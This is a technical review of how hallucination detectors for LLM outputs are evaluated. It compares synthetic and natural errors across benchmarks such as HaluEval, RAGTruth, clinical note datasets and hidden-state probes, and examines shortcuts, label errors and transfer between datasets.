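Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately on each benchmark's training data and tested it on the same benchmark. They compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge with only a prompt. The table gives both models' F1 scores. The base rates and most of the balanced accuracies can be calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy the paper reports.

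| Test set | Base rate | Fine-tuned, F1 | Fine-tuned, balanced accuracy | Judge, F1 | Judge, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.996 | 99.6% | 0.825 | 81.5% |
| RAGTruth | about 18% | 0.671 | about 81% | 0.617 | 82.5% |
| TRIVIA+ | about 35% | 0.663 | about 74% | 0.694 | 76.6% |

The judge's F1 is 21 points lower on RAGTruth than on HaluEval, but its balanced accuracy is slightly higher. The lower F1 is therefore due to RAGTruth's lower base rate, and the judge found the requested errors no easier than the natural ones. The fine-tuned detector's balanced accuracy is almost 19 points lower on RAGTruth. Training helped far more on requested errors than on natural ones, which suggests that the requested errors share some feature that a detector can learn.

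The datasets also differ in length. HaluEval's sources average 344 characters and its answers are a few words long, while RAGTruth's answers to questions average 119 words, which leaves many more places for an error. The fine-tuned scores are somewhat optimistic because Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data.

SelfCheckGPT, another detector that needed no training on these benchmarks, did perform better on the requested errors, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on HaluEval and under 0.60 on RAGTruth. It checks an answer against several newly generated answers and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. An answer that ChatGPT was asked to get wrong will usually conflict with answers generated without that instruction, whereas a natural error may recur in them. RAGTruth's long answers may also contain faithful details that the new answers omit.

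Chen and colleagues' results show poor evaluation transfer between benchmarks. Of the six detectors in the study, the plain LLM judge had the lowest F1 on HaluEval and the highest on TRIVIA+. The rank correlation between HaluEval and TRIVIA+ is −0.89, close to a complete reversal, and between HaluEval and RAGTruth it is −0.09. This evidence is limited, since the study covers only six detectors, five of which use a prompted LLM in some form, and several scores are close together. The results also do not measure training transfer, because Chen and colleagues trained a new detector for each benchmark.

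Chen and colleagues also plotted the answers. They used an entailment model to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, then reduced the embeddings to points on a plane, where similar texts tend to lie close together. HaluEval's wrong answers form a cluster apart from the correct ones, while in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ the faithful and unfaithful answers are mixed. The plot does not show what separates HaluEval's clusters. Detection is still possible when the answers are mixed, since the fine-tuned detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 on RAGTruth.

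### What a detector can learn instead of checking the source

Length is one likely cause of the separation. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) found that HaluEval's wrong answers to questions average 66 characters and its correct ones 14. The prompt may have contributed to this gap, because it allowed the wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one. About 90% of the correct answers have fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have an F1 of about 0.93 without using the question or the source. Only the fine-tuned detector in Chen and colleagues' study scored higher.

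Style is another possible clue. HaluEval's correct answers come from existing datasets, while ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. In the summarisation part, a classifier could label nearly everything correctly by learning to tell ChatGPT's prose from a journalist's. A detector can also identify some wrong answers without the source, because one of the four error patterns for question answering is an answer that is too general or too specific for the question.

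Friel and Sanyal left HaluEval out of their benchmark because they expected success on such cues not to carry over to natural errors. But length can carry over. *The Illusion of Progress*, which tests detectors on question answering, found that natural wrong answers also tend to be longer, and that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. In RAGTruth, too, the number of errors rises with the length of the response, if only because a longer text has more room for them. In TruthfulQA, however, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the true answers are longer and more hedged than the false ones, so a detector that had learned from HaluEval to classify long answers as false would do worse than guessing.

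The size of the gap also varies. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. Hallucinated answers contained a number only slightly more often than faithful ones (71% against 67%).

Not every requested error is easy to detect. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) tested four embedding models without source documents. A model succeeded if the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's than the wrong answer's was, so guessing would succeed half the time. The models succeeded on 88% to 97% of 500 pairs from HaluEval. Marín then had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, at about the same length as the correct answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write plausible false answers to the same questions. Success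 rates fell to 69–78% on the person's answers and 73–76% on Claude's.

Marín attributes the high scores on HaluEval to traces that the instruction to fabricate leaves in the text. Something particular to HaluEval, such as its very short correct answers, is a more likely cause, because Claude was also told to fabricate and its answers were about as hard to detect as the person's. Marín's experiment contains no natural LLM errors, so it cannot show whether carefully requested errors resemble them.

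Natural data can also contain shortcuts. In RAGTruth, 86% of Llama-2-7B's business descriptions contain an error, compared with 46% of its summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues tested a rule that flags every business description and nothing else (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025). Its ROC-AUC was 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal activity. A detector can therefore score well on RAGTruth overall even if it is poor at finding errors in summaries.

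### Wrong labels

A near-perfect score on HaluEval is also suspicious because some of the labels may be wrong. If ChatGPT sometimes wrote a correct answer when asked for a wrong one, that answer was still labelled a hallucination. A detector that compared answers with sources would disagree with such labels, but one that recognised ChatGPT's style would agree with them. The fine-tuned detector disagreed with only 0.4% of all labels, so either ChatGPT almost always wrote wrong answers when asked, or the detector learned to predict the labels without comparing answers with sources.

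Chen and colleagues measured the effect of wrong training labels in TRIVIA+, where they had reliable labels for comparison. They changed 15% of the training labels, either at random or by substituting the verdicts of annotators who had been outvoted. In another version, an LLM judge supplied all the training labels, which agreed with the human labels 74.9% of the time. The fine-tuned detector tolerated wrong labels fairly well, with its F1 on correctly labelled test data falling from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. Plain accuracy fell by about three to four points with realistic errors and did not fall with random ones. The F1 scores showed no such difference, so they do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that realistic errors are more harmful.

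Wrong labels in the test data did more damage. The LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt had a true F1 of 0.692, but it scored 0.929 against labels from the judge without those examples. The two versions share most of their prompt, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a correct answer. A benchmark labelled by an LLM will inflate the score of any detector that resembles the labeller.

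### Sources over 5,000 characters

TRIVIA+ can also be used to test how source length affects detection, which matters because people often want summaries of long documents. All six detectors had a lower F1 on sources over 5,000 characters than on sources under 1,000. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.725 on the short sources to 0.504 on the long ones, and the LLM judge's fell from 0.712 to 0.621.

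Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors get sharply worse on long sources, but hallucinations also become less common, falling from 40% of answers with short sources to 28% with long ones. Even if the judge kept its overall recall and false-positive rate at every length, its score would drop from about 0.73 to 0.64. This accounts for the judge's whole decline, if the test data has the same base rates as the full dataset. The same calculation predicts a drop of about nine points for the fine-tuned detector, but its score fell by 22. The extra drop may have occurred because the team removed the longest 16% of examples from the detector's training data to save memory.

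The questions also differ. Half of the answers to questions from DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning about a paragraph, contain errors, compared with 14% for questions about Covid-19. If the short and long groups contain different mixtures of these questions, they differ in more than source length. A better test would keep the answer the same and lengthen its source, for instance by adding irrelevant text.

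### Errors in real conversations

In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, researchers still chose the questions and the documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* introduces AuthenHallu, a set of 400 conversations that real users had with LLMs in 2023, each with two queries and two replies. The team kept only English conversations, left out requests for stories or code, grouped the rest by topic and took the most typical ones from each group. Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) contain an error, and the rate reaches 60% for questions about mathematics and numbers.

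AuthenHallu, however, provides little evidence about summaries. In 157 of the 251 replies, the error is a false statement about the world, and most queries come without a source document. Another 85 conflict with the user's request, a category that includes replies that fail to do what the user asked. Only nine conflict with the conversation. The labels are also less reliable than RAGTruth's, since three people labelled the first half of the conversations, with an agreement of 0.59, and one person labelled the second half alone. A summary benchmark could adapt AuthenHallu's way of choosing material by using documents that users had asked an LLM to summarise.

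### Training on requested errors, testing on natural ones

Chen and colleagues leave training on one benchmark and testing on another to future work, but Zhang and colleagues' chatbot experiment provides some evidence from dialogue. Training on HaluEval's dialogue errors worked better on natural answers than training on entity swaps, but not as well as training on rewritten answers. HaluEval's cues therefore did not make the training useless, though Friel and Sanyal measured the large length gap in question answering, and it may be smaller in dialogue. Zhang and colleagues caution that even their own rewritten errors may differ from unintended ones. They suggest prompts that make a model more likely to hallucinate without telling it to, which would produce elicited errors.

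*Osiris* (Shan, Bauer and Manning, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on errors induced in a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, then tested it on the natural errors in RAGTruth. The model had higher recall than GPT-4o, with competitive precision and accuracy. This is a useful result for a small model, but high recall is easy to reach on RAGTruth. When Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, it flagged 97.6% of the unfaithful summaries, but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful.

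Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on natural data, using RAGTruth's training responses from all three tasks. On the same tests, its F1 was 0.68 for question answering but 0.59 for summaries, where it missed 45% of the unfaithful ones. It still did better than GPT-4-turbo, which scored 0.48 on summaries, because 64% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful, a much higher share than for GPT-4-turbo. Newer judges are stronger, but 0.59 is a rough target for a detector trained on requested errors.

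HaluEval and RAGTruth would suit a test of transfer on summaries, because both draw articles from the CNN/DailyMail training set. A developer could train on HaluEval's 10,000 pairs and test on RAGTruth's 3,768 CNN/DailyMail summaries, after removing any articles that occur in both. The likely obstacle is HaluEval's faithful summaries rather than its errors, because people wrote the faithful summaries and ChatGPT wrote the unfaithful ones. LLMs wrote every summary in RAGTruth, so a detector that had learned to recognise an LLM's style would flag nearly all of them. Replacing HaluEval's human-written summaries with faithful ones by ChatGPT would remove that cue, but someone would first have to check that the replacements were faithful.

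## Clinical notes: facts removed from the source against natural errors

When a language model writes a note on a medical consultation, it is summarizing the transcript. Errors in such notes can be rare, as with the best prompt in Asgari and colleagues' study. To get enough errors to test detectors, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, removed facts from transcripts and left the notes unchanged. They then ran the same detectors on notes containing errors that LLMs had made themselves. Both sets are clinical summaries, so the comparison avoids the change of task and subject that complicates many others.

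### Leave-N-Out

BN and colleagues create hallucinations by deleting facts from a consultation transcript and leaving the clinical note unchanged. They call this method Leave-N-Out, where N is the number of deleted facts. Their dataset has 570 transcripts. In an invented example, a patient says that she takes ibuprofen for her knee and, when the doctor asks about allergies, mentions penicillin. The note reads "Takes ibuprofen for knee pain. Allergic to penicillin." If someone deletes the exchange about allergies from the transcript, the second sentence of the note becomes a hallucination. If they also delete the mention of ibuprofen, the note contains two hallucinations.

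As with MiniCheck's unchanged claims, a detector can't identify the error from the note's wording alone. The method also provides an error count for each note, while most synthetic datasets provide only a yes-or-no label.

Completely deleting a fact from a transcript is difficult because the fact may come up more than once. For example, if a patient's allergy is deleted from one part of the transcript but the doctor repeats it ten minutes later when choosing an antibiotic, a note that mentions the allergy is still faithful. BN and colleagues had medical scribes, who write notes for doctors, correct the edited transcripts.

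Nearly all the errors made by removing facts from the source are extrinsic, because a deletion can't create a contradiction, such as a left knee where the source says right. BN and colleagues define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" the opposite way from Maynez and colleagues, so readers need to swap the labels when comparing these error types with those in other datasets.

The deleted facts were also true of the patient. When a model hallucinates, it is more likely to write something that notes usually contain, such as "no known allergies", which may be harder for a detector to flag.

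### The natural set

For the second set, LLMs wrote notes on consultations from ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations. According to *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025), which later reused the data, clinical experts put each statement into one of four classes: hallucination, inference, misunderstanding or no factual error. A misunderstanding is a misinterpretation of something in the transcript, so the set includes intrinsic errors, which Leave-N-Out mostly lacks.

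BN and colleagues call these hallucinations natural, but they varied the prompts to induce errors, so some are elicited. The errors are still suitable for testing transfer because a model made them, but the prompts partly determined how often errors occurred and what kinds they were.

The "inference" class raises a separate problem because clinicians are supposed to infer things. *Beyond Literal Summarization* describes a patient with burning stomach pain after meals who has taken ibuprofen daily for six months without food. Listing peptic ulcer disease in the note as a working diagnosis is good practice even if nobody named it during the consultation. In the paper, an LLM judge checked notes on 100 consultations under two sets of instructions. It flagged 35.2% of claims on average when it accepted only explicit statements, and 9.1% when it also accepted reasonable medical inferences and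 could look up terms in medical references. Human annotators flagged 10.4%. The judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims despite the similar averages, but the drop from 35.2% shows how much an error count can depend on whether inferences are accepted. This also affects Leave-N-Out. If the doctor's stated diagnosis is deleted from the source but the symptoms remain, the diagnosis in the note may still be a fair inference.

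### Correlation with the number of errors

BN and colleagues score each detector by the absolute correlation between its output and the number of errors in each note:

|r| = |Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(eᵢ − ē)| / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (eᵢ − ē)²]

where sᵢ is the detector's score for note i, eᵢ is the number of errors in that note, and s̄ and ē are the averages. A value of 1 means that the score follows the error count in a straight line, and 0 means that it has no linear relation to it. The absolute value puts two kinds of detector on one scale, since a faithfulness score should fall as errors increase and an error count should rise.

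The measure needs no threshold, but it is a poor guide to how a detector would perform in use. A method that always reports twice the true number of errors has a correlation of 1, as does one that reports the right number for every note but points to the wrong sentences. Long notes contain more statements and probably more errors, so a method that only counted words might do fairly well. Because the measure ignores the sign of the correlation, even a useless detector gets a score above zero. Random numbers assigned to 200 notes would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.06.

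### FENICE

The detector with the highest Leave-N-Out score was FENICE, which combines claim splitting with an entailment model. Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, have GPT-3.5, or a small model trained to imitate it, split the summary into claims. For each claim c and source sentence s, the entailment model then gives

score(s, c) = P(s entails c) − P(s contradicts c)

and FENICE keeps the highest score over all source sentences.

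FENICE takes two further steps to find support that a single sentence doesn't provide. In one example, the claim is that the rugby player Billy Vunipola is set to return from injury, but the best-matching sentence calls him "the 24-years-old player", and the pair scores only 0.6. FENICE finds other mentions of the same person in the article, puts the name into the sentence and scores it again. If a claim still scores below 0.8, FENICE tries every run of five consecutive sentences and then the whole document. The summary's score is the average of its claims' scores.

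Because FENICE keeps the highest score, a contradicted claim gets about the same score as one absent from the source. In the Eiffel Tower example, the third source sentence contradicts a claim in the Wednesday summary, which might give −0.9. The first source sentence isn't about reopening and gives about 0, so FENICE keeps the 0.

FENICE had done well on news. Its balanced accuracy averaged 72.7% on the labelled datasets that Tang and colleagues collected, compared with 71.5% for AlignScore and 70.5% for the trained version of SummaC. On the newest summaries in those datasets, the longer passages helped most, adding about 10 points to the 61.5% that FENICE scored with single sentences. Scirè and colleagues also tested it on 338 summaries of 26 stories averaging nearly 12,000 tokens, where it scored 66.2% and AlignScore scored 61.3%.

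### Results on the two sets

BN and colleagues compared general-purpose detectors with their own methods, which count errors. The simplest method prompts an LLM once with the transcript and the note and asks for the number of errors. A more complex one extracts a list of facts from each text, uses an LLM to match the two lists, and counts the facts in the note that have no match. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations. SummaC-ZS is the version of SummaC without trained weights.

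| Detector | Leave-N-Out | Natural set |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Fact extraction and matching by an LLM | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Counting with a single prompt | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| AlignScore | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. If the 570 transcripts are independent, each Leave-N-Out correlation has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.07. The interval is wider if several transcripts come from the same consultation. FENICE's lead over fact matching and SummaC's lead over AlignScore are both well within that margin, but the gap between the top two and the bottom two is larger.

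The reliability of the results on natural errors depends on the number of notes. With 200 notes, the interval would run from 0.23 to 0.48 for fact matching and from −0.04 to 0.24 for FENICE, so fact matching would very probably be better. With 100 notes, the two intervals would overlap considerably. Fact matching's lead over the single prompt is less certain in either case. SummaC and AlignScore did about as well as chance.

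The correlation can fall on natural errors even if they are no harder to detect. In Leave-N-Out, the researchers choose how many facts to delete, so the error counts can vary widely. If most natural notes have no errors or one, the counts vary less, and that alone will lower the correlation.

The results for fact matching limit how much a narrower spread of error counts can explain. Suppose each detector's score is the true count plus random noise, and the noise is the same on both sets. Fact matching would then fall from 0.43 to 0.36 if the natural counts had about 80% of the spread of the Leave-N-Out counts. The same spread would lower FENICE from 0.45 to about 0.37. FENICE fell to 0.10, so something about the natural errors, or the notes that contain them, must have affected it more than fact matching.

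The type of error is a likely reason. After the penicillin allergy is deleted from the transcript, an entailment model will find no sentence that comes close to supporting it. When a model misstates something from the conversation, the relevant passage is still in the transcript and shares most of its words with the false statement. For example, a weak entailment model may accept a claim that the left knee hurts because the transcript has a similar sentence about the right knee.

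### Two conclusions that seem to conflict

BN and colleagues conclude that performance on Leave-N-Out "does not reliably predict" performance on natural hallucinations, and that their own LLM-based detectors, developed on Leave-N-Out, "generalize well" to natural ones.

The table supports the first conclusion. FENICE and fact matching were the top two detectors on the synthetic Leave-N-Out errors, with almost the same score, but on the natural errors fact matching had more than three times FENICE's correlation. A developer who picked the detector with the best Leave-N-Out score would have chosen FENICE. The synthetic ranking was still useful for ruling out SummaC and AlignScore, which were the two weakest detectors on both sets. The rank correlation between the sets is 0.6, but five detectors are far too few to estimate it well.

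"Generalize well" is a fair description of fact matching if it means that the correlation fell little between the two sets. A correlation of 0.36 is still modest, because the detector's count then accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of errors. The single prompt kept only a little over half of its correlation.

The second conclusion isn't evidence of training transfer either, because BN and colleagues didn't train their detectors on the deleted facts. They wrote prompts for existing LLMs and set thresholds, using the synthetic data to see what worked. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), which refers to the study as "our work", describes the detectors as "trained on fact-controlled data", but the original abstract says only that the team "developed" them using it. The difference matters because comparing a handful of prompts gives a team far less scope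 to fit the quirks of its data than training a classifier such as FactCC does.

The two conclusions are compatible because a synthetic set can be good enough for debugging a method even if its scores poorly predict how that method will perform on natural errors.

### Why matching facts may hold up better

Fact matching checks whether each fact in the note has a counterpart in the transcript, so it works the same way whether somebody deleted the counterpart or the model invented the fact. It should also catch misunderstandings, because an LLM can directly compare short statements such as "pain in the left knee" and "pain in the right knee."

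FENICE also splits the note into claims, so that step can't be the whole explanation. But FENICE compares the claims with the raw transcript, and conversation is difficult for an entailment model to handle. If the doctor asks "Any allergies?" and the patient replies "Just penicillin", neither sentence alone supports the claim that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Extracting facts from the transcript first turns the exchange into one statement. An LLM is also more likely than a small entailment model to match "burning chest sensation" with "heartburn" when they describe the same complaint.

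Part of fact matching's advantage over FENICE may arise because it outputs a count, which BN and colleagues compare with another count, whereas FENICE outputs an average. One false claim therefore lowers FENICE's score by a tenth for a note with 10 claims and by a fortieth for a note with 40. If the natural notes vary more in length than the Leave-N-Out notes, that alone would lower FENICE's correlation. Scoring FENICE by the number of claims below some threshold would remove this difference.

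If the LLM misses a fact when it reads the transcript, a faithful statement of that fact in the note will have no match, and the method will count it as an error.

### Training on requested errors

Two other medical projects did train detectors on synthetic errors. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote medical texts at four requested levels of error, from none to errors that could lead to unsafe treatment. GPT-4o then graded the texts, and the team kept those whose grades closely matched the requested levels. In a version where the small model Llama-3.2-3B wrote and graded its own training data, training on the 3% of examples that passed this filter raised its F1 from 0.13 to 0.22, while training on all of them raised it only to 0.14.

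With GPT-4o's data, the average F1 of five models at separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 0.66 to 0.83. Most of the gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, which had flagged almost nothing before. Excluding Llama-3.2-3B, the average rose from 0.79 to 0.83. GPT-4o did not improve.

Twelve physicians graded the 840 test texts, so the labels are good, but the errors are not all natural, because language models wrote the texts under the same instructions to include errors of a given severity. Aali and colleagues observe that the models also made mistakes nobody had requested, and the test cannot separate these from the requested ones. The results do show some transfer to new tasks. On 85 consultation notes, a type of text absent from the training data, GPT-4o's F1 on the four levels rose from 0.62 to 0.67, though the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

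### MedHal

Lamarche and colleagues come closer to testing training transfer, because they trained on synthetic medical errors and tested on BN and colleagues' natural set. Their training dataset, MedHal, has roughly 800,000 examples from four tasks. For question answering, an LLM turns a question and a wrong answer into a statement, such as one naming insulin instead of metformin as the usual first treatment for type 2 diabetes. For information extraction, the false value comes from another patient's record, so a 10-year-old is described as 16. For summarisation, an LLM takes a true sentence and changes a number, adds a negation or substitutes an antonym, turning "high-frequency" receptors in the ear into "low-frequency" ones. The fourth task uses existing pairs of medical sentences labelled for entailment. Experts who checked 400 examples agreed with about 91% of the labels.

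The summarisation errors closely resemble FactCC's swaps, but an LLM generates them instead of rules. They contradict the source, whereas Leave-N-Out removes supporting facts from it.

The table gives macro-F1 before and after training on MedHal. The natural test has 170 statements, 88 without errors and 82 with serious hallucinations. Its scores have a margin of about ±0.07. In Medec-UW, medical students planted errors in clinical notes. Hall-Gen-DI contains summaries written by LLMs.

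| Model | MedHal's own test | Natural set | Medec-UW | Hall-Gen-DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| MedLlama3-8B | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.41 → 0.67 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.54 → 0.27 |
| HallOumi-8B | 0.37 → 0.90 | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.46 → 0.69 |

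Every model improved by at least 13 points on new synthetic errors, but four of the five barely improved on the natural statements. Llama-3-8B ended at 0.90 on MedHal's test and 0.52 on the natural statements, where random guessing would score about 0.50.

HallOumi, the exception, gained 20 points. It started from a low score, since it had labelled nearly everything in MedHal's test as faithful, and some of its gain may come simply from flagging more often. But this can't explain the whole gain, because Llama-3-8B, the model HallOumi was built from, received the same training and did not improve. HallOumi's developers had already trained it to check claims against documents. Lamarche and colleagues suggest that medical training allowed it to use this earlier skill, which fits the results, though one model is weak evidence. FaithLens, a general-purpose detector with no MedHal training, had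 the best score on the natural set, at 0.70.

Lamarche and colleagues conclude that their training helps on data annotated by people, and for HallOumi it does on all three sets. But the high scores on Medec-UW are weak evidence about natural errors. The students planted each error so that it contradicted at least two other parts of the note. The false sentences always concern a diagnosis, a treatment or something similar, while the true ones are random sentences from the notes, so a model may be able to classify some sentences by topic alone. Each true sentence is also removed from the note before the model sees it, and the remaining text may not support it. A model that applied the strict definition of faithfulness would reject some sentences labelled as correct.

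Hall-Gen-DI deserves less weight because its contents are unclear. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes 100 summaries that five models wrote from 20 patients' hospital records. But Lamarche and colleagues' appendix lists Hall-Gen-DI as 248 summaries of abstracts.

Their results also allow a check on evaluation transfer with more detectors than the five above. For the 13 models and methods without MedHal training, the ranking on MedHal's synthetic test has a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking on the natural set. With 13 detectors, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.88, so the synthetic test probably helps in choosing a detector, but how much is uncertain. The ranking on Medec-UW's planted errors has a correlation of only 0.32 with the natural ranking. The ranking on Hall-Gen-DI, whose errors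 also come from LLMs, has a correlation of −0.14 with the ranking on the natural set, and FaithLens came first of the 13 on one and last on the other.

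## Reading hallucinations from a model's internal activity

The clinical detectors compared one text with another. A probe instead reads the numbers that a language model computes while it processes a source and a summary. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, known as a hidden state, which depends on the source and on the words so far. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether a token belongs to an unsupported passage. In its simplest form,

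P(token i is unsupported) = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the token's hidden state, w and b are weights that the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. On the Wednesday summary, a good probe would output low values until it reached the word "Wednesday". It can do this while the model is still writing, at almost no extra cost.

A developer can save hidden states as the model writes, or feed a finished text through the model and record the hidden states at each word. The second method is called forced decoding. It is the only one that works for planted errors, because the model did not write them.

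### Probes trained on natural and on edited text

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on both natural and synthetic errors. To collect natural errors, they had Llama-2-13B summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, reply in conversations using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from lists of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest passages that would have to change to make each response faithful, and a token counted as unsupported if at least two annotators marked it. In one article, for example, forecasters first predicted seven to 11 hurricanes and later six to nine, but Llama's summary gave the range as "six to 11". Of the 4,684 summaries, 28% contained an error.

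For synthetic errors in summaries, the team used *BUMP*'s human-edited pairs. For the other two tasks, they kept a human-written response and changed the source so it no longer supported that response. The table gives F1 for whole responses. The word-probability method flags responses to which Llama gave a low average probability. The coin flip flags responses at random, at a rate tuned for the best F1.

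| Trained on | Tested on | Summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | Natural errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic errors | Natural errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Word probability, no probe | Natural errors | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Coin flip | Natural errors | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Synthetic errors | Synthetic errors | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Natural errors | Synthetic errors | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

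On restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on synthetic errors was almost perfect at detecting new synthetic errors but no better than chance on natural ones. On summaries, it did clearly better than chance on natural errors, but worse than the probe trained on natural errors. Some of that gap may be because the team had 1,778 synthetic summaries and 4,684 natural ones. They used matching amounts of synthetic and natural data for the other two tasks.

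Only 28% of the natural summaries are unfaithful, compared with half of the synthetic ones. This lower base rate may account for a little under half of the fall from 0.86 to 0.66 on summaries.

A separate professional annotator scored only 0.55 on the natural summaries, so the labels are hard to reproduce. The probe may have scored higher than this annotator partly because it learned the habits of the people who labelled its training data.

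Most layers contain some information about hallucination. Probes reached 95% of their best score as early as layer 4 and usually did best between layers 10 and 20. On summaries, however, the score rose again and peaked near the last layer. Combining all the layers raised F1 on summaries from 0.73 to 0.75, but the gain was not significant.

CH-Wang and colleagues also plotted scores by type of error, but for summaries they used *BUMP*'s planted errors. Extrinsic errors were easier to detect than intrinsic ones at every layer. If natural errors follow the same pattern, probes will do worse on intrinsic errors, which may be the more common type. *HALoGEN* (2025) reports that 83% of the hallucinations in stronger LLMs' summaries were intrinsic.

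### Surprise instead of lack of support

A probe trained on planted errors may learn to detect improbable words instead of errors. Suppose that after "reopen on" Llama gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.7, "Wednesday" 0.2 and "Sunday" 0.001. When Llama wrote the natural responses, it always chose between its two most probable tokens, so it could have written "Wednesday" but not "Sunday". A person who plants an error can write either. If the hidden states reflect how improbable a word was, the probe can find many planted errors from that alone, and it will then miss natural errors to which Llama gave a high probability.

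The results on conversations and restaurants fit this explanation. Probes trained on natural errors worked on synthetic ones, but probes trained on synthetic errors did not work on natural ones. This would make sense if probes learn to recognise missing support from natural errors but surprise from synthetic ones, since synthetic errors also lack support. On all three tasks, the probe trained on synthetic errors also scored within two points of word probability, which is consistent with it having learned little beyond surprise. However, the two methods could score similarly without flagging the same responses.

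The results on summaries fit less well. The probe trained on natural errors had an F1 of 0.17 on planted ones, which implies that it caught only about a tenth of them. It should have caught many more if it had learned to recognise missing support. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that *BUMP*'s different annotation instructions may explain the low score. The threshold could also be the cause, because the probe was trained on natural errors only in Llama's summaries, while people wrote the ones in *BUMP*. It might give all human-written summaries scores below the threshold, even if it ranks the edited ones higher. F1 cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the team did not report ROC-AUC.

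A direct test would insert only words to which the model assigns high probability, such as "Wednesday" in the example, and train a new probe on them. If that probe did no better on natural errors than one trained on improbable words, low probability could not be the main obstacle. None of the studies described here included this test. One result does rule out the simpler explanation that forced decoding alone spoils the signal. CH-Wang and colleagues fed Llama-2-13B's responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2, trained probes on their hidden states, and found no significant difference in detection. Those two models had not generated the text, but they probably also assigned it high probability because they are closely related to the model that had.

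### Transfer between tasks

The same team trained probes on natural errors from one task and tested them on another, using equal amounts of data. A probe trained on summaries had an F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions. But on summaries, probes trained on conversations and restaurant descriptions scored 0.67 and 0.65, close to the 0.70 of a probe trained on summaries. The paper describes a general lack of transfer, which is true for the other two tasks but much less so for summaries. Word probability alone scored 0.64 on summaries, so the probes from other tasks may add little to it.

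Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested this possibility on ten datasets covering trivia, mathematics, sentiment and other tasks, but not summarisation. They trained each probe on a model's own answers, labelled right or wrong. Within a dataset, probes worked better when they read the hidden state at the exact words of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe reading Mistral-7B this way reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output probabilities.

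Most probes also did better than chance on other datasets. But little of this advantage remained when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score that output probabilities achieved on the same dataset. The exceptions were mostly probes trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. They conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one. There is therefore little assurance that a probe trained on trivia answers will detect errors in summaries, where the error may be a true statement that the source doesn't contain.

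Even when the task stays the same, hidden states may add little to a strong baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first combined all the information available from a model's output. Adding the hidden states from which the model produced its answers then raised ROC-AUC by only about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Neither task was summarisation. When a probe beats a single measure of surprise, much of its lead may therefore come from the weakness of that measure.

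### Reading text that another model wrote

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers written without a source document. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each entity by searching the web, so the probes learned to detect factual errors, and a perfect probe would not flag the 1889 summary. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, so the errors were partly elicited.

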